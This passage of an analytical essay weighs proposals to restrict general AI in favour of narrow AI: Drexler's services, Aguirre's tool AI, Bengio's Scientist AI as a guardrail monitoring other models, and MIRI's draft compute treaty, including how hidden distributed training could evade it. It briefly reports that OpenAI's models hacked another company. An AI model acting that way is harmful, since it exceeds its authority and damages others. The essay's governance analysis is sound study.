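In 1969 American officials could wait for a germ attack and answer it with other weapons, because the Soviet germ programme did the United States no harm unless the Soviet Union used it. A lead in AI could do lasting harm to a rival's position without an attack or any other single act that would justify retaliation. For example, it could help the leading state read secret communications, design weapons faster and improve its AI further.

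A substitute for frontier AI therefore has to either stop the other side from gaining the lead, as sabotage or a mutual limit would, or make the lead harmless. Nuclear weapons can protect a state that falls behind from invasion, but not from the other harms the lead makes possible.

How much a lead matters depends on whether it grows. Suppose two countries' AI systems double in capability every year and one country is six months ahead. The leader's systems are always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If its lead lets the leader double its capability every six months instead, its systems are almost six times as capable after two years. A government that expects the ratio to stay constant can accept being behind, but one that expects it to grow may think it has to act immediately.

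Historical precedents give reason to doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it could not stop the Soviet Union from building its own or from blockading West Berlin. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have gained more from spreading general-purpose technologies through the whole economy, which took decades, than from inventing them first. However quickly AI designs weapons, an army still has to build and test them and train people to use them.

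AI might spread faster than electricity did, because a country can copy software almost instantly and AI can help with its own adoption. The Pentagon's 30-day target aims to shorten the delay in adoption. But factories and training still take time, and so would turning a research lead into military superiority.

If leads in frontier AI are short or slow to become useful, a state could stay slightly behind the frontier without much danger. It would need reasonably recent models, chips and enough engineers to catch up if a rival began to pull away. This would be easier than finding a complete substitute, but it would work only if the state could tell how far ahead the rival was.

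## Proposals to restrict general AI and keep narrow AI

A government that gave up frontier AI could still use other kinds of AI. Several writers have proposed ways to avoid the systems they consider dangerous and use the rest for most of the useful work. They disagree about what makes a system dangerous, so they would rule out different systems.

### Where each proposal draws the line

The engineer K. Eric Drexler sees the danger in building AI as a single mind with goals of its own. As an alternative, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation, image recognition and engineering design. A translation service could have expert knowledge of history, philosophy and chemistry and still only translate. Its job ends with each text, so it has no reason to make long-term plans. When customers want something new, other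 services help people design, build and test it. The finished product does not keep changing itself, so developers can test it thoroughly before anyone uses it.

Drexler does not propose a ban, but he argues that people have little to gain from agents (systems that pursue goals by taking actions) that can rewrite themselves without limit. He accepts agents built for a particular task and sets no limit on how capable AI services may become. He writes that together these services would amount to general AI, so his proposal is a safer version of general AI rather than a different technology.

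The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants governments to ban AI systems that match or exceed the most capable humans in all three of autonomy, generality and intelligence. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), a later version of *Close the Gates*, he defines autonomy as acting independently, generality as handling many kinds of task and adapting to new ones, and intelligence as capability at mental work. Other systems can count as tool AI if people can control them. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, used that term in 2012 for software like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user.

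*Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep The Future Human on what to build instead, gives examples of systems with only one of the three properties. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, which beat the best players of the board game Go, is capable. Systems with two would stay legal but need much more care. To enforce this limit, Aguirre proposes hard caps on the computing used to train and run AI. Developers of systems with all three properties would also face strict liability, which means paying for any harm even if they were not careless. More limited systems would be exempt.

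Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, objects mainly to agency. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. One part suggests theories to explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. The system could learn about any subject, including how deceptive agents behave, but it would have no goals. Because even a forecast can influence events, such as how people vote in an election, users could ask the system to predict what would happen if it did not exist.

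The Scientist AI is a proposed substitute for frontier AI, but it is not narrow. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build it, divides agency into the ability to affect the world, the pursuit of goals, and intelligence, and wants to limit only the first two.

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe, whoever built it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so the treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations that developers use in training.

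| Training | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10²² operations | No report or approval needed |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Developers report it first, use only listed methods and need approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| New model, more than 10²⁴ operations | Ban, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exemption |
| Further training of an older model, more than 10²³ operations | Ban |

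DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would begin below the level of some existing models. People could keep using those models. The technical body could exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety tests and other activities it considered safe, but either the United States or China could veto an exemption. The draft encourages research on specific uses, such as drug discovery, materials and climate modelling, but restricts research on better AI chips and better ways to train general AI.

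A limit on computing does not separate narrow AI from general AI. ESM3, a protein model released in 2024, took slightly more than 10²⁴ operations to train. A successor that used as much computing would need an exemption even though it would handle only proteins, while a small chatbot would need no approval.

### A drug-design system that plans its own experiments

Suppose a company has a system that designs drug molecules, plans experiments to test them and uses the results to design better ones. It designs molecules better than any chemist, so its capability is high.

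The system is not very general if the company trained it only on molecules and proteins. But to plan experiments well, it may also have to read papers about an unfamiliar disease, or work out that a strange result came from a contaminated sample. The company will be tempted to add a general language model for these tasks, which would make the combined system much more general.

An AI system's autonomy depends more on what the company using it lets it do than on the model. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes an arrangement in which AI keeps checking hypotheses against new results while scientists choose which experiments to run. The company could instead connect the same software to a robotic laboratory and leave it to run experiments for weeks.

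| Version | Autonomy | Generality | Capability | Treatment under Aguirre's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry model; scientists choose the experiments | Low | Low | High | Build it |
| Chemistry model; it runs the laboratory alone | High | Low | High | Build it with guaranteed limits on what it does |
| General model at the level of top scientists; scientists choose the experiments | Low | High | High | Build it with great care |
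| The same general model; it runs the laboratory alone | High | High | High | Do not build it |

Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a probability of failure and a reason to believe that probability. Suppose the chemistry model orders 1,000 compounds a year, and a safety check wrongly approves a dangerous compound once in every 100,000 orders on average. The chance of at least one such mistake in a year is about 1%. A regulator could decide whether that is acceptable, but only if the company can show how it arrived at the 1 in 100,000 figure.

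Bengio and colleagues would avoid the autonomous versions by having the planner only report probabilities. Suppose a drug failed in mice, and it is equally likely that it never reached the tumour or that it reached the tumour and did nothing. One test has the same chance of a positive result under both explanations, so its result wouldn't help the scientists decide between them. Another has a 90% chance of a positive result under the first explanation and 10% under the second, so a positive result would raise the probability of the first explanation from 50% to 90%. A system that only reports these probabilities shows the scientists which test to run without pursuing a goal. But if the company writes a short program that always orders the most informative test, the combined system is an agent again, because it acts towards a goal.

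### Progress up to late 2026

The Scientist AI has attracted substantial funding. Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million to it in September 2026. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had donated computing resources in July 2026. LawZero said the resources would be essential for training and evaluating core components at scale, so the full system was evidently still some way from completion.

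By early July LawZero had also published a formal safety case. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains the idea behind it. Companies train current models to please users, and this training may teach the models to choose answers for their effects. LawZero never trains the Predictor, the central component of its system, to act or hold a conversation. It argues in the safety case that the Predictor will therefore not develop hidden goals, but acknowledges that the argument rests on assumptions and does not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes.

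For now, LawZero aims to make frontier AI safer rather than replace it. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that its immediate goal is a guardrail for existing models, with a rival to ChatGPT or Claude as a later possibility. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) similarly describes a system that would monitor other models and block harmful actions. A good guardrail would make general agents safer and probably easier to sell, so it could prolong their use.

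Drexler's prediction has come only partly true. Many companies sell AI as specialised services, but these services often run on a single general model.

The treaty is still a draft. Scher and colleagues, who published a version in conference proceedings in July 2026, write that the political will for it does not exist yet. They suggest introducing it in stages, beginning with measures to build trust. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two MIRI researchers, advises against smaller steps that would let AI development continue, because it might then be too late to stop.

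### Giving tools autonomy and combining them

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, argues that agents will outcompete tools. A company that has a person approve every step must pay that person and wait for each approval. An agent can also learn faster, because it chooses what to look up, what to compute and which examples to study. Users therefore gain by turning their tools into agents. Events have largely supported this argument, since the leading AI companies now sell models that fill in forms and write and test software by themselves.

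How much users gain from AI autonomy depends on how quickly they can test the results. Zitnik points out that a computer can check many mathematical ideas almost instantly and for almost no money, while each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. If an experiment takes 14 days and a scientist needs one more day to approve the next, removing the approval step shortens the cycle by only about 7%. If software takes one minute to test and a programmer needs ten minutes to approve the next version, removing that step makes the cycle 11 times as fast. A limit on autonomy would therefore slow drug design only slightly but slow programming a great deal, and programming is probably frontier AI's largest source of revenue.

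Aguirre can fairly reply that Gwern describes a market without rules, and that strict liability would make autonomy expensive. But there would be constant pressure to get around the rule. The third version of the drug-design system is legal, and a short program could turn it into the fourth. Critics of mirror life rejected a bacterium with built-in safeguards for a similar reason.

Another objection is that people can combine narrow tools into something general. Drexler agrees, and regards combining them as the purpose of his design. Aguirre also welcomes combinations, as long as no component comes close to general human ability and people can follow and control what the whole system does. A regulator would then have to examine the whole system rather than each part. The draft treaty limits the computing used in each training run, so these limits would not cover a general system made of many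 small models. The draft also does not count prompting, or any other technique that leaves the trained model unchanged, as a method for creating frontier models. Its general ban on activities that bring superintelligence closer might cover such a system, but inspectors would find that ban much harder to apply than a numerical limit.

### Checking chips and research

Narrow and general AI run on the same chips, so a data centre could be using them to design medicines or to train a forbidden model. Scher and colleagues reply that frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips and that very few companies can make them. Under their treaty, anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years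 to perform 10²⁴.

Someone who secretly linked ten such clusters could reach 10²⁴ in about 73 days, if the clusters worked together without losing speed. The draft therefore also restricts research on training a model across scattered sites. In April 2026, MIRI's Technical Governance Team examined whether such hidden training could undermine an international limit.

Inspectors may be able to tell training from ordinary use, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips. Telling narrow training from general training is harder. The draft gives inspectors access to the code and data of every run above 10²² operations, and protein sequences should be easy to distinguish from internet text. But some companies would be tempted to describe a general model as medical technology. A drug company might also hesitate to show its methods to inspectors from a rival country,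 even though the draft forbids inspectors to remove data.

Better training methods would gradually weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. After two years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what previously took 9 × 10²⁴, which is more than twice the computing DeepSeek-R1 needed. In December 2025 the MIRI team suggested that developers who are catching up with existing models might improve their training efficiency as much as 60-fold a year. Parties to the treaty would then have to lower the threshold repeatedly or stop research into better training methods.

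Carlsmith, in his 2026 analysis of restraint, considers research harder to restrict than computing. Governments can find data centres, but a few people working on better methods are much easier to hide, and the surveillance needed to catch them all would itself be frightening. He thinks a large coalition could make a limit on computing work for at least a few years, but doubts it could last for decades. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, so this is a serious objection to their plan, though less serious if a few years would be enough to make general AI safe.

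The permission to keep using existing models may also be out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that ordinary use of those models would do little to bring superintelligence closer, but they warned that governments would have to control use as well as training once AI could do a large part of AI research. Since then, AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI's models have hacked another company. A treaty written today would probably have to restrict what people do with existing models, which would leave more work for narrow AI.

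### Dangerous narrow systems

A narrow AI system can still help people kill. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, reported that they had set their drug-design software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX. They did not make any of the molecules, and making a nerve agent is difficult. But the draft treaty encourages this kind of software.

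Aguirre accepts that tool AI could give criminals the skills of a team of chemists. He proposes strict rules on which systems developers may release to the public, because anyone with a copy of a model can usually remove its safety measures. He also expects scams, lost jobs and addictive personalised content. He argues that societies can manage these risks as they manage other powerful technologies, but that they could not control a superhuman agent.

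The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on governments adopting the other rules. General models can help chemists too, so a switch to narrow AI would not create this danger. The switch would become a regrettable substitution only if governments became less vigilant because they had dealt with general AI, or if the money freed by a limit paid for many more systems like the one Urbina tested.

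### Normal technology and the cost of waiting

Some people think general AI needs no special limit. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They want governments to make society more resilient rather than try to stop AI from spreading. If they are right, a limit on general AI would prevent little harm, so even an excellent narrow substitute would not justify it.

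Anthropic's rapid growth is hard to reconcile with very slow adoption, though other kinds of work may change more slowly than programming. Carlsmith asks people who dismiss the danger of losing control of AI what they would think of restraint if they changed their minds, but he does not try to persuade them to.

People who take the danger seriously still have to consider what they lose by waiting. Aguirre admits that curing diseases would take longer without the most powerful AI, and he considers this a real loss. But he expects scientists with good tools to achieve nearly everything people want, and humanity could still build more powerful systems later, once it knew how to do so safely. Carlsmith suspects that the plan would sacrifice more than Aguirre hopes.

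Narrow AI can reduce the harm of waiting for superintelligence by preventing some deaths in the meantime. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If safe superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, then, counting only people alive today, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If narrow AI prevented a third of the deaths during the delay, the threshold would fall to 0.5 points. Carlsmith thinks that delay could easily meet a threshold like this for several years, though perhaps not for decades, and that future generations are a reason to wait longer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom he cites, considers only people alive today and concludes that even a perfectly managed pause should last a few years at most.

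### Whether a limit would produce the substitute

Research on CFC substitutes more than doubled after the Montreal Protocol. Aguirre expects something similar for AI, with companies improving and specialising smaller systems once they can no longer build bigger ones. Chips might also become cheaper for narrow uses if nobody could use them for very large training runs.

The effect may well be weaker than it was with CFCs, because a cap on production made CFCs scarcer every year, whereas an AI model does not run out. If people are allowed to keep using the general models of 2026, a company has little reason to pay for a narrow system that does the same job. A strict limit on the use of old models would give narrow AI a larger market, but everyone who depends on those models would lose more.

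For many tasks, the substitute for general AI is a person. A company that lost its coding model would still need software, but no narrow system can manage a whole programming project, so the company would probably hire programmers. Much of the money would then go to wages rather than narrow AI.

A limit on research could even slow progress on narrow AI, the proposed substitute. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation in 2017, and AlphaFold, a narrow system, uses a version of the same idea. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed for language models about seven-fold. Their proposed treaty would restrict work on the next advance of this kind and on better chips, although narrow AI would benefit from both. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, did not restrict research on refrigerants.

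Skilled people could probably move to narrow AI more easily than money could. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and much of what they know would be useful for building a protein model. Some also have reasons to move besides money. In October, Bengio (2026) urged employees of frontier AI companies who care about safety to leave. It is too early to tell how many will. A legal limit would be more effective than an appeal because it would also eliminate the work they are being asked to leave.

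So far, funding for alternatives is tiny compared with frontier AI revenue. LawZero's original $40 million is less than half a day of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and the Canadian and German commitment equals two or three days. A limit on general AI would most likely attract investment to fields where narrow systems already work well, such as drug design, materials and driving.

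### Who would profit, and whether any company resembles DuPont

The leading AI developers are in a very different position from DuPont when it came to support limits on CFCs.

| | DuPont, 1986–1988 | Leading developers of general AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing product | Low profits and too much capacity | Very fast growth in revenue |
| Substitute | A few skilled chemical firms could make it | Many specialised firms can build narrow systems |
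| Price of the substitute | 5 to 10 times higher | Often lower for each use |
| Prospect of a limit | Likely after the ozone hole | Neither the United States nor China has agreed to one |
| Competitors abroad | The treaty would bind them | They could carry on |

Specialised companies have the clearest interest in a limit on general AI. A maker of protein models would no longer have to compete with each new version of GPT, if its own models were exempt or small enough to fall under the limit. Driverless-taxi companies would gain less, because general models do not yet threaten their business.

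The developers of general AI might profit from a limit on training if they could keep selling their existing models. Suppose a company has revenue of 100 a year and spends 30 on running its models and 60 on training their successors, which leaves a profit of 10. If a treaty banned such training for all companies, the profit would rise to 70, as long as customers stayed and prices didn't fall. But prices might well fall, because several companies have similar models and none could get ahead by building a better one. Investors who paid for the prospect of automating most work would also lose most of what they hoped for. The companies can therefore expect more from growth than from a freeze.

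Nvidia would probably do well under Aguirre's plan, since he expects smaller systems to need huge numbers of chips too. It would do badly under the MIRI treaty, which restricts research on better AI chips and allows a limit on annual chip production. Nvidia's gift to LawZero is not evidence that it supports either proposal, because the Scientist AI also runs on chips.

Google comes closest to DuPont's position. It developed AlphaFold and GraphCast, its sister company Waymo runs driverless taxis, and its advertising business does not depend on being first to superintelligence. It could lose the race for general AI and still have narrow products to sell. But it also sells one of the leading general models, and a limit that applied only in the United States would leave its Chinese competitors free to overtake it, which is the kind of disadvantage DuPont refused to accept.
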